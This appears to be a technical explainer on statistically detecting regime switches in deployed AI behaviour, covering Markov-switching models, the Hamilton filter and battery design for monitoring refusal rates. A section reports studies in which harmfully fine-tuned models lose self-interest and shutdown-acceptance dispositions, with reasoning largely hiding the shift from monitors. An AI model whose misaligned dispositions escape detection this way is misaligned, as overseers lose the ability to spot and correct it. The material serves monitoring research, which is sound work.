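# Testing whether an AI system's behaviour switches between discrete regimes: Markov-switching models and identification-robust tests

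## What a behavioural regime is and what a test for one asks

In statistics, a regime is a state with its own fixed parameters that generates the data for as long as it lasts. For an AI system, the parameter might be the rate at which a chatbot refuses borderline requests. If that rate is 5% for some weeks, then 10%, then 5% again, the chatbot has two regimes; if it stays at 5%, there is only one. Users and auditors see only daily counts of refusals, which vary by chance even when the system hasn't changed, so they have to infer whether chance is enough to explain the variation.

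The question of whether behaviour has switched regimes arises because AI systems change after release. Developers test language models, the text-producing systems inside chatbots, for harmful traits before release. But Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a model that passes on release day may not be the same model a month later. Providers update models without changing their names, and businesses fine-tune them, meaning that they train them further for a specialised job. Kaplan calls a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, its *disposition*. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, frames the operator's problem statistically, as determining whether the system has entered a new regime. On this view, a shift in refusals is better treated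 as a regime change than as a string of isolated errors. Methods for determining this are still unsettled. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI systems and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it.

The data usually come from a *battery*, a fixed set of test prompts sent to the system at every measurement. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) gave about a hundred short tasks to 16 models, most of them daily, in the second half of August 2026. Every model's score moved from day to day, enough to change the rankings, but none showed a consistent trend up or down. In a July trial, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dipped slightly between the 26th and the 27th, and on the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The change could explain the dip, but chance alone can move a score on a hundred pass-or-fail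 questions by several points, so an unchanged model could have produced it too. Kaplan makes the point more generally. If a misalignment rate goes from 0.4% to 0.9%, nobody can say whether that is a real change without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ.

### Four pictures of a monitored metric

Suppose an operator sends the same battery every day and plots the refusals. Four quite different processes could lie behind the plot.

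The refusal rate may be constant, with measurements scattered around one level because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. The rate may change once and stay changed, as it might when the provider replaces the model offered under the same name. It may move back and forth between a few levels, as it would if a service alternated between two versions of a model. Or it may drift in steps too small for anyone to tell when they happened.

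Computer scientists who study *concept drift*, the way the data that a learning system receives change over time, have a similar classification. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) describes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the same four types. In this literature, "gradual" drift is a transition during which the old and new patterns are both active, so for a while it looks like switching. The slow slide that most people would call gradual is called "incremental".

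A single equation can produce most of these patterns. Write the refusal rate on day t as a + b·s, where s is 0 or 1. If s is always 0, the rate is constant. *Lecture on the Markov Switching Model* (Kuan, 2002) describes the other possibilities for this type of equation. If s is 0 up to some date and 1 ever after, the series has a single structural change. If a fresh coin toss sets s every day, the series jumps about and no level lasts. If s depends on whether some observed quantity has crossed a cut-off, the equation is a threshold model. If s tends to stay where it is but sometimes flips, it is a Markov-switching model. The equation can't produce drift, because s has no values between 0 and 1. Drift needs something like the smooth-transition model, which *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) describes, where the weight moves gradually from one set of parameters to the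 other.

An operator or auditor needs a different response to each of the four pictures. A single pre-release score stays accurate only if the system is constant. After one lasting change the old score is wrong, but a new round of tests corrects it, and there is a specific date to check in the change log. If the system switches repeatedly, a new round of tests measures only the current regime, and the result holds only until the next switch. An average over several months doesn't describe the system's behaviour on any one day, so the auditor needs a separate rate for each regime and the share of time the system spends in it. Under drift, every score gradually becomes less accurate, and there is no single date to investigate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in 189 commercial model services over about four months.

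### Chains, durations and a constructed example

A *Markov chain* is a random sequence of states in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. The *transition probability* is the chance of moving from one regime to another between observations. With two regimes, it is enough to know p11, the chance that regime 1 continues to the next day, and p22, the same chance for regime 2, because the chances of leaving are 1 − p11 and 1 − p22.

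These numbers determine how long a regime tends to last. Regime 1 lasts exactly k days if it continues k − 1 times and then ends, which has probability p11^(k−1) × (1 − p11). Its average length, called the *expected duration*, is 1/(1 − p11) days. A regime with a 95% chance of continuing each day lasts 20 days on average, though a single spell may last two days or sixty.

In this invented example, an operator sends a chatbot 200 borderline prompts every day and counts the refusals. The chatbot refuses 5% of the prompts in regime 1 and 10% in regime 2, and the staying probabilities are p11 = 0.95 and p22 = 0.90.

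| Constructed example | Regime 1 | Regime 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 5% | 10% |
| Average refusals out of 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Chance of staying until the next day | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Expected duration | 20 days | 10 days |
| Long-run share of days | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The standard deviations are calculated by treating the 200 replies as independent, each with the same chance of refusal. The shares in the last row come from a formula in *MSTest* (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2026) that applies to any two-regime chain. The long-run share of regime 1 is (1 − p22)/(2 − p11 − p22), which here is 0.10/0.15, or two-thirds. The durations give the same share, since an average cycle lasts 30 days and regime 1 takes up 20 of them.

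This chatbot's long-run refusal rate is 6.7%, which is not its rate in either regime. An auditor who runs the battery every day for a week, starting on a random date, has about a 49% chance (2/3 × 0.95⁶) of seeing only regime 1, and in that case could reasonably report a steady 5%. Knowing today's regime doesn't help predict later ones for long. If regime 1 is running now, the chance that it is running ten days from now is 73%, and after a month it is about 67%, the long-run share.

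Sorting the days into regimes by eye won't work either, because a day with 14 or 15 refusals is about as likely under one regime as under the other. Part of the evidence for switching is in the order of the days, since high counts cluster when regimes persist, and a histogram of the counts doesn't show that order.

The staying probabilities are plausible. In Hamilton's 2016 survey, the official dating of US business cycles implies a 0.95 chance that an expansion continues from one quarter to the next and a 0.78 chance that a recession does. At that rate, recessions last about four and a half quarters on average.

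A single lasting change is the special case of this framework in which p22 = 1, so the system never leaves regime 2 once it enters. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, argues that the more general form is usually the better starting point. A model with one break at a known date implies that an observer could have predicted the change with certainty from the first day, which is implausible. Because the change came from something imperfectly predictable, a complete model has to assign it a probability. And if policy changed once, it is prudent to allow that it may change back. Hamilton's argument is about economic policy, but it seems at least as strong for software, where reverting to an earlier version is routine.

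### From Goldfeld and Quandt to Hamilton

Economists first developed the model to study economic problems. By the early 1970s Richard Quandt had proposed a model in which each observation comes from one of two regression equations, chosen with a fixed probability and independently of earlier choices. Goldfeld and Quandt (1973), in *A Markov model for switching regressions*, dropped the independence assumption and made the probability of each regime depend on the previous one, using a constant table of transition probabilities. Their survey of the same year, *The Estimation of Structural Shifts by Switching Regressions*, already uses the modern vocabulary. In it, a regime is one of a finite, usually small, number of possible settings of a model's parameters, and the null hypothesis is that there is only one regime. Goldfeld and Quandt also recognised that the problem is hard because the investigator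 doesn't know which observations belong to which regime.

According to Hamilton (2005), Cosslett and Lee were the first to calculate the likelihood of the 1973 model correctly, in 1985. Meanwhile, engineers working on speech recognition had developed closely related models called *hidden Markov models*.

*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) made the method popular. The paper treats the parameters of an autoregression, an equation that predicts a series from its own past, as the outcome of a Markov chain that the analyst cannot observe. It also gives an algorithm for estimating the parameters and inferring when they shifted. Hamilton applied the method to postwar US national output and found recurring shifts between positive and negative growth, which he proposed as an objective way to define recessions.

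That result is less robust than its fame suggests. Boldin's *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model* re-estimated the same specification on revised output figures and recovered similar estimates only with the original sample period and one set of starting values. Two other solutions fitted the data better, and neither matched the division into recessions and expansions. The original solution disappeared when the sample was extended. These findings don't discredit the model, which became a standard tool. But software that fits two regimes returns two sets of parameters whatever the data, and a plausible interpretation of them is not evidence that two regimes exist.

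### What the test asks

A test can supply that evidence. It compares a *null hypothesis*, here that the series has one regime, with an *alternative*, here that it has two. *Monte Carlo Likelihood-Ratio Tests for Markov Switching Models* (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2026) covers the general case, in which the null can be any number of regimes and the alternative any larger number. The analyst computes a statistic from the data and rejects the null if the statistic is larger than would be plausible if the null were true.

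A test's *size* is how often it rejects a null that is true. An operator who tests twenty stable metrics at a size of 5% should expect one false alarm. A test's *power* is how often it rejects a null that is false, so a test with low power often misses real switching. A "no change" result from such a test is almost no evidence of stability, so Kaplan wants every report of "no change" to state how large a change the test could have missed.

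The usual statistic compares likelihoods. The *likelihood* of a model is the probability of the observed data under it, given particular parameter values. The analyst finds the values that make the likelihood as large as possible under the null, does the same under the alternative, and takes twice the difference in logarithms:

LR = 2 × [log-likelihood with two regimes − log-likelihood with one regime]

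This *likelihood-ratio statistic* is never negative, provided both maximisations succeed, because the larger model includes the smaller one as a special case. A test needs a threshold above which chance is no longer a good explanation. That threshold could depend on *nuisance parameters*, which are unknown quantities that affect the statistic's distribution but are not being tested. In the refusal example, the null leaves one nuisance parameter unspecified, the single refusal rate, which could be 5%, 7% or any other value.

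In ordinary problems, if the null is true and there is enough data, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends only on how many extra free parameters the alternative has. This rule applies, for example, when the operator knows that the provider updated the chatbot overnight and wants to compare the days before and after. Suppose the battery drew 10 refusals out of 200 the day before and 20 out of 200 the day after. Under the null, both days share one rate, best estimated at 7.5%; under the alternative, the rates are 5% and 10%. The statistic is 3.67. The alternative has one extra parameter, and a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test narrowly fails to reject the null at the 5% level even though refusals doubled. With two days of data on each side and the same rates, the statistic doubles to 7.34 and the test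 rejects the null.

In that case the operator knew the date of the change. If the date is unknown and the system switches back and forth at random, the chi-squared rule no longer holds, because a series with only one regime contains no information about p11 and p22.

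## Turning a model's behaviour into a series that can be tested

A recorded series can move even when the system stays the same. How much it moves depends on which prompts the operator sends, how many, how often and at what settings, and on who or what scores the replies. A poor choice on any of these can hide a real switch or create a false one.

### Fixed or fresh prompts

An operator can send the same prompts in every round or draw new ones each time from a large pool. With new prompts, each is an independent draw, so each reply has the same chance p̄ of being a refusal, where p̄ is the average refusal rate across the pool. The number of refusals among n replies then follows a binomial distribution with variance n·p̄(1 − p̄). For 200 prompts and an average rate of 5%, the variance is 9.5, which gives the standard deviation of 3.1 in the example of the chatbot with two refusal rates.

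A fixed battery of unlike prompts produces a steadier count. Some prompts almost always draw a refusal and others almost never do, and neither kind adds much variation from day to day. If prompt i has its own refusal chance p_i and the replies are independent, the variance of the count is

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = n·p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p_i − p̄)²

The last sum is never negative, so the variance is at most the binomial variance, and the two are equal only if every prompt has the same chance of refusal.

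The difference can be large. Suppose that in regime 1 the chatbot always refuses 5 of the 200 prompts, refuses another 10 half the time and never refuses the rest. The average count is still 10, but the variance is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.6. Suppose that in regime 2 the chatbot also always refuses 10 of the prompts it never refuses in regime 1, which raises the average to 20. A count of 14 can then come only from regime 1, whereas under binomial noise it could easily come from either regime. The only count that both regimes can produce is 15.

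Real refusals seem to cluster near "always" and "never". Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at different settings. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same label every time. The rest were concentrated in a few topics, especially requests for copyrighted text. A battery of deliberately borderline prompts would include more prompts with a refusal probability near one half, so its noise would be closer to binomial.

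*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) found a similar pattern in another count, the number of brands that chatbots name in an answer. Across repeated answers to one question, the variance was 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean. Pooled over 250 questions, it was 1.40 to 1.54 times the mean, because the questions differ. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because in a smaller set of answers the ratio rose from 0.94 to 2.37 when the brand names were extracted a second time, and because the paper corrects an earlier version that had partly analysed synthetic data.

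Results from a fixed battery of prompts apply only to those prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and says the two need different methods for estimating uncertainty. Wang (2025) makes the same division in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separating *prediction noise*, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Someone who cares only about a specific set of questions has to deal only with prediction noise.

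The fixed battery is usually better for detecting a switch, because fresh prompts add variation unrelated to any change in behaviour. It also lets the analyst compare two days prompt by prompt. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, suggest how much this can help. If the analyst compares only overall scores, two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable. Comparing them question by question, with several answers averaged for each question, lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

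### How many prompts, and what more prompts can't fix

Noise in the measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so halving it takes four times as many. The operator can get those replies by adding prompts or by repeating each prompt several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repetition helps when the questions are a random draw. If their difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. This limit doesn't apply to a fixed battery, since its questions don't vary between rounds. Even so, adding new prompts is usually better than repeating old ones, because new prompts also cover more of the system's behaviour.

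Many batteries ask each question in several wordings. These paraphrases add less information than independent prompts would, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. If m wordings of a question have correlation ρ with each other, the variance of the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent prompts. With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, that factor is three. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times larger on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times larger on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages.

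This inflation appears in full when the operator draws new questions each round. In a fixed battery, the topic shared by a question's wordings doesn't by itself add noise from day to day, but an update that alters the model's answer to that question can change six replies at once and look like a broad change. In both cases the analyst should treat a question and all its wordings as one unit, a *cluster*, and resample or count whole clusters.

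Other disturbances affect every prompt on the same day. The provider may run the model on different hardware, or the software that collects the replies may cut some of them short. The refusal rate itself then wobbles from day to day. If it does so with standard deviation τ, the variance of a count from fresh prompts becomes

n·p̄(1 − p̄) + n(n − 1)τ²

which is more than binomial. Statisticians call this *over-dispersion*. At an average rate of 5% and a daily wobble of one percentage point, a battery of 200 prompts measures the rate with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, against 1.5 without the wobble. With 2,000 prompts the figures are 1.1 and 0.5. No number of prompts brings the noise below one point, because all of them share the disturbance.

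An analyst who assumes binomial noise will miss real switches when a fixed battery's scores vary less than that assumption predicts, and will mistake ordinary bad days for a second regime when the series is over-dispersed. Running the battery twice in quick succession helps to tell which case applies. The difference between the two runs shows how much the answers vary by themselves, and any additional variation between days comes from something that affects the whole battery.

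### Interval, temperature and model name

The interval between rounds determines which regimes can be seen. In the invented example, an operator who measured weekly would miss many short spells of either regime. A weekly round in regime 1 has a 77% chance of being followed by another in regime 1, which would suggest an average duration of 31 days instead of 20. Regime 2 would appear to last about 15 days instead of 10. Transition probabilities refer to a particular interval, so rounds should be evenly spaced, and at the same hour if the system has daily or weekly cycles. Each round should also be short, because a round that straddles a switch gives a count typical of neither regime.

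Frequent measurement is practical. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the retailer Target that samples product recommendations every four hours and scores them with a language model. It compares each run with the previous seven days, or about 42 runs, and compares those seven days with the previous thirty days to catch slow decline.

The *temperature* setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. Setting it to zero reduces noise but doesn't remove it. In Larsen's data, between 5% and 12% of requests got different labels across five runs at temperature zero, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature one. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests at temperature zero, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

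The safest temperature for testing a model is the one its users get. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. In a simple true-or-false test, temperature zero rounds each answer's probability to 0 or 1, which raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 in one of Miller's examples. The rounding could also hide a switch in a monitored series. If a prompt's chance of refusal at normal temperature rises from 10% to 30%, users get three times as many refusals, but the temperature-zero answer stays the same.

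The operator must also choose which model name to call. Providers offer aliases, which they can redirect to a newer model, and dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update to the alias chat-latest on 24 June, and OpenAI updated it again on 7 October. A series collected through an alias includes such replacements, which suits a study of what users experience, while a series from a snapshot should exclude them. In 2023 OpenAI promised not to make changes that affect the outputs of a pinned snapshot, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. But Żatuchin points out that a provider can still change how it serves a snapshot, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely or adding a safety filter. Running the same battery on both names helps to separate these causes.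 A shift in the alias series alone suggests a new model, while a shift in both suggests a change in the service or the scoring.

### Kaplan's instrument and the reasoning setting

Kaplan built a measuring instrument that takes many of these precautions and tested it on changes of known size. It has three batteries of prompts. The first tests whether a model declines resources and influence that its task doesn't require, and the second tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two has 30 questions, with six wordings per question, for a total of 180 prompts. The third has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, each in a single wording. A separate language model labels every reply, and the *aligned rate* is the percentage that show the desired behaviour.

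In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, the self-interest score fell by about 18 points after harmful training, but the overall score showed no detectable change. An operator who tracks only an average over dispositions, instead of keeping the batteries separate, could miss such a switch.

Kaplan first ran a *null test*, in which every model answered every prompt twice, to measure how much the readings move when nothing has changed. Across 40 model configurations, the two self-interest readings typically differed by about 3 points, with an average difference of 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

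Most of this noise came from the models' answers. When the labelling model scored the same 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the main self-interest comparisons, labelling accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73% to 96%. The rest came from changes that differed from question to question. Adding more questions would therefore have improved precision much more than using a better labelling model.

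The smallest shift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On the self-interest battery, this was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in text before it answers, with reasoning on. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. On the harmful-request battery, it was 11 to 23 points. Smaller shifts were detectable with reasoning on because Qwen already gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little, but this also left almost no room to record an improvement.

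To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan compared each model with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data are harmless. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

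| Change in self-interest aligned rate, in points, by harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training data were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights showed a change that grew steadily with the harmful share. When 75% of the data were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and to 42% with it off. Measurements of the model's internal state also changed steadily as the harmful share increased.

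Very little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% model, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the self-interest shift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan considers three explanations, which may all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may restore the influence of the original safety training. Reasoning also pushes every version of the model towards the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see, though this ceiling can't explain a 30-point gap.

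The results come from two small models and from deliberate fine-tuning, so they don't show how often a provider's update would hide a change in this way. But they show that a "no change" result can apply only to the setting tested. With reasoning on, Kaplan could bound the 75% model's shift at about 3 points in either direction, but that bound doesn't apply to the same model with reasoning off. An operator should therefore keep a separate series for each setting and record how much reasoning the model was allowed. A provider that shortened reasoning at busy times could make a model alternate between two aligned rates without changing its weights. An outside tester would see two real regimes in the service, but would be wrong to attribute them to a change in the model's training.

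Kaplan's work also gives an example of a shared disturbance. Readings for the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers. The largest gap shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so much of it seems to have come from replies that were hard to label.

### When the judge changes

Most automated monitoring uses a second language model, the *judge*, to decide which replies count as refusals. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 replies. They agreed on 89% of them, but Llama labelled 87% as refusals and Haiku 80%. Replacing Llama with Haiku would therefore lower the measured refusal rate by almost 7 points, even if the replies stayed the same. If a provider alternated between the two judges under one name, the series would look just like one from a system with two regimes.

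A judge with a constant bias is much less harmful. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that ordinary error bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. They become more misleading as the number of replies grows, because more replies shrink the random noise but not the judge's bias. This is a serious problem for claims about the level of a score. Kaplan argues that in claims about change, the bias cancels if it is the same before and after, unless the judge can't detect that kind of change at all.

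Judges sometimes change, however. Most are commercial models that their providers can update, and operators also edit the judge's instructions. Nesen and colleagues rewrote their judge's instructions mainly to make its output easier for software to read. On almost the same test set, the share of product pairs that the judge flagged then fell from 24% to 20%. Among product substitutes, the share of poor recommendations that it caught fell from 63% to 32%.

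In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured two such changes on about 1,500 chatbot answers, scored from 0 to 1 on five qualities. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised the average score on four of the qualities by 0.02 to 0.07. Giving the original judge stricter instructions lowered the helpfulness score by 0.15. On a separate set of text summaries, the stricter instructions lowered the overall score by 0.23.

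Li's remedy is a set of *anchors*, answers that people scored before monitoring began. The current judge re-scores them alongside the new answers. Since the anchors and their human scores stay fixed, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones can change only if the judge does. If that gap shifts at about the same time as the main series, the judge is the likely cause of both shifts.

This works only if the operator checks the anchors often enough. Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers and switched to the new judge partway through. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new answers, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on the chatbot data and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A larger, artificial change in the judge led to a worse error with the sparse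 anchors. The main series triggered an alarm long before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the monitored system in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot data.

An operator without human scores can use stored replies in a similar way. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that it can be rescored. If the series drops in June, the operator gives May's replies to the current judge. If they now score lower than they did in May, the judge has changed, and rescoring the whole archive with one judge makes the series consistent. If they score the same, something else caused the drop. A few scores may differ even if the judge hasn't changed, because judges are somewhat random. For 9 of 154 requests to Qwen 2.5, Larsen's judge gave mixed labels to five identical replies.

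Stored replies test only the judge, but a *frozen reference model* can also expose faults in the rest of the process. This is an open model whose weights the operator keeps and runs unchanged. Kaplan included the unmodified model in every session for this purpose, which revealed the differences between servers. If the reference model's score moves while the scores of the stored replies hold steady, the likely cause is the hardware or the software that collects the replies. If only the monitored system's score moves, the operator has much better grounds for attributing the shift to a change in that system.

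## Fitting a Markov-switching model

An operator who has ruled out changes in the judge and the hardware still has only a series of daily numbers. To find regimes in them, the operator needs a model that gives the probability of each number under each regime, and a way to combine those probabilities without knowing which regime was active each day.

### Hamilton's equation

Hamilton's 1989 model was built for continuous measurements, such as an average score. Dufour and Luger (2016), in *Identification-robust moment-based tests for Markov-switching in autoregressive models*, write it in a form where both the mean and the variance can switch:

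y_t = μ(s_t) + φ_1·[y_(t−1) − μ(s_(t−1))] + … + φ_r·[y_(t−r) − μ(s_(t−r))] + σ(s_t)·ε_t

Here y_t is the measurement on day t, and s_t is that day's unobserved regime, 1 or 2. The regime's mean, μ(s_t), is μ1 or μ2. The coefficients φ_1 to φ_r determine how much each of the previous r days' deviations from its own regime's mean carries over to day t. The last term is noise, where ε_t is drawn independently each day from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ(s_t) scales it by σ1 or σ2. The regime follows a Markov chain with staying probabilities p11 and p22 and is unaffected by the noise.

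Suppose the two regimes have mean refusal rates of 5% and 10%, and the model includes only the previous day's rate, with φ_1 = 0.3. Yesterday the system was in regime 1 and the measured rate was 7%, two points above the mean. Today's expected rate is 5.6% if regime 1 continues and 10.6% if the system has switched, so the full change in the mean appears at once. Hamilton (2005) also describes a version in which a constant switches and φ_1 multiplies yesterday's raw value. After a switch in that version, the expected rate moves 70% of the way to its new level on the first day and 91% by the second. The first version suits cases where a provider replaces a model overnight.

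The carry-over terms make today's expected value depend on earlier regimes as well as today's, so the calculations must track combinations of regimes. With one earlier day there are four combinations, and with the four earlier quarters in Hamilton's model of US output there are 32. Hamilton's 2016 survey shows that the analyst can treat each combination as a separate regime, after which the calculations are the same as for a model without carry-over. If all the φ coefficients are zero, the equation becomes a hidden Markov model with normal noise.

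### The version for refusal counts

A count of refusals out of 200 is not a continuous measurement, and its natural distribution is the binomial. Zhang, Mukamel and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Spectral Learning of Binomial HMMs for DNA Methylation Data*, set out the model that is needed, though for genetics. At each position along a genome, a laboratory reads some number of DNA fragments and counts how many carry a chemical mark. The chance of a mark depends on a hidden state that follows a Markov chain. With prompts in place of fragments and refusals in place of marks, the probability of y refusals among n replies in regime j is

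f_j(y) = C(n, y) · θ_j^y · (1 − θ_j)^(n−y)

where θ_j is the refusal rate of regime j and C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y replies from n. The number of replies can differ from day to day, so a few failed requests do no harm.

This model has four unknowns: the two rates and the two staying probabilities. The normal model without carry-over has six because it needs a separate standard deviation for each regime, whereas the variance in a binomial model follows from the rate. Having no separate variance parameter is a risk when the battery's noise isn't binomial, as with over-dispersed counts. *Penalized estimation of flexible hidden Markov models for time series of counts* (2019) mentions the Poisson and negative binomial distributions as alternatives for counts and warns that a poor choice of distribution can have severe consequences.

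### The filter

If the analyst knew the regime on every day, the likelihood would be a simple product. Because the regimes are hidden, the likelihood is a sum over every possible sequence of regimes, and 60 days allow more than 10^18 sequences. The *Hamilton filter* computes the same likelihood in one pass through the data. *Markov Switching Models* (Kole, 2010) derives the filter from Bayes' rule. For two regimes, it has two steps.

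Let a_t be the probability that the system is in regime 2 on day t, given only the earlier days. This is the *predicted probability*. When day t's count y_t arrives, Bayes' rule turns it into the *filtered probability* b_t:

b_t = a_t·f_2(y_t) / [a_t·f_2(y_t) + (1 − a_t)·f_1(y_t)]

The numerator is the chance of being in regime 2 and seeing this count. The denominator is the chance of seeing this count at all.

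The next step uses the transition matrix, the table of staying and leaving probabilities. The system can be in regime 2 tomorrow either because it is there today and stays, or because it is in regime 1 today and leaves:

a_(t+1) = p22·b_t + (1 − p11)·(1 − b_t)

The analyst then returns to the first step with the next count. For the first day, analysts usually set the starting probability of regime 2 to its long-run share, but they can also use one half or estimate the probability along with the model's other parameters.

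The same calculation also gives the likelihood. Each denominator is the probability of one day's count given all the earlier ones, so their product is the probability of the whole series. In practice the analyst adds their logarithms instead.

### Three days by hand

The invented chatbot again receives 200 prompts a day. In regimes 1 and 2, respectively, its refusal rates are 5% and 10%, and its probabilities of staying in the same regime the next day are 0.95 and 0.90. The long-run share of regime 2 is one-third, so a_1 = 1/3. The operator counts 16, 18 and 9 refusals on three successive days.

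The binomial formula gives 16 refusals a probability of 0.0206 in regime 1 and 0.0644 in regime 2. Bayes' rule then gives

b_1 = (1/3 × 0.0644) / (1/3 × 0.0644 + 2/3 × 0.0206) = 0.0215 / 0.0352 = 0.61

and the prediction for the second day is

a_2 = 0.90 × 0.61 + 0.05 × 0.39 = 0.57

The second count, 18, has probabilities 0.0063 and 0.0875, so

b_2 = (0.57 × 0.0875) / (0.57 × 0.0875 + 0.43 × 0.0063) = 0.95

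a_3 = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.86

The third count, 9, has probabilities 0.1277 and 0.0021, so

b_3 = (0.86 × 0.0021) / (0.86 × 0.0021 + 0.14 × 0.1277) = 0.09

| Constructed example | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals out of 200 | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Predicted probability of regime 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the count in regime 1 | 0.0206 | 0.0063 | 0.1277 |
| Probability of the count in regime 2 | 0.0644 | 0.0875 | 0.0021 |
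| Overall probability of the count | 0.0352 | 0.0525 | 0.0202 |
| Filtered probability of regime 2 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

A count of 16 is three times as likely in regime 2 as in regime 1, but regime 2 is only half as common, so the first day is inconclusive. Each additional refusal multiplies the odds of regime 2 by 2.1, so 18 refusals are much stronger evidence than 16. The third day's count of 9 is about 60 times as likely in regime 1 as in regime 2, which outweighs the prediction in favour of regime 2. The earlier days still matter. If 9 had been the first count, the filtered probability of regime 2 would have been 0.01 instead of 0.09.

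The product of the three overall probabilities is 0.000037. Its logarithm, −10.20, is the log-likelihood of the three days at these parameter values.

### Filtered and smoothed probabilities

A filtered probability uses the data up to the day in question. A *smoothed probability* also uses the later data. Once the filter has reached the last day, the analyst works backwards. If c_t is the smoothed probability of regime 2, then c_t equals b_t on the last day, and on every earlier day

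c_t = b_t × [p22·c_(t+1)/a_(t+1) + (1 − p22)·(1 − c_(t+1))/(1 − a_(t+1))]

For the second day of the example, this is

c_2 = 0.949 × [0.90 × 0.091/0.856 + 0.10 × 0.909/0.144] = 0.69

The smoothed probabilities of regime 2 for the three days are 0.71, 0.69 and 0.09. The low third count reduces the second day's probability from 0.95, because regime 2 has only a 10% chance of ending each day. Since the system was very likely in regime 1 on day 3, it is more plausible that it was in regime 1 throughout and that the 18 refusals occurred by chance. The first day's probability rises from 0.61 because a high count followed it.

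An operator who has to decide today whether something has changed can use only filtered probabilities, and some alarm rules for live systems build on them. An auditor working out afterwards when a system switched should use smoothed probabilities. A compromise is to wait for a little more data. Since 2005, Hamilton has published a recession probability for each quarter after seeing one further quarter of output figures, and these probabilities have tracked the official recession dates very well.

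Those probabilities use parameters estimated only from the data available at the time. Many published "filtered" probabilities instead use parameters estimated from the whole series, so they include information from later days. This makes the filter look better at spotting changes early than it would have been in use.

### Estimating the parameters

In the example, the refusal rates and staying probabilities were known. Usually the analyst has to estimate them by maximizing the likelihood. The standard method is *expectation-maximization*, or EM, which alternates between guessing the regimes and re-estimating the parameters.

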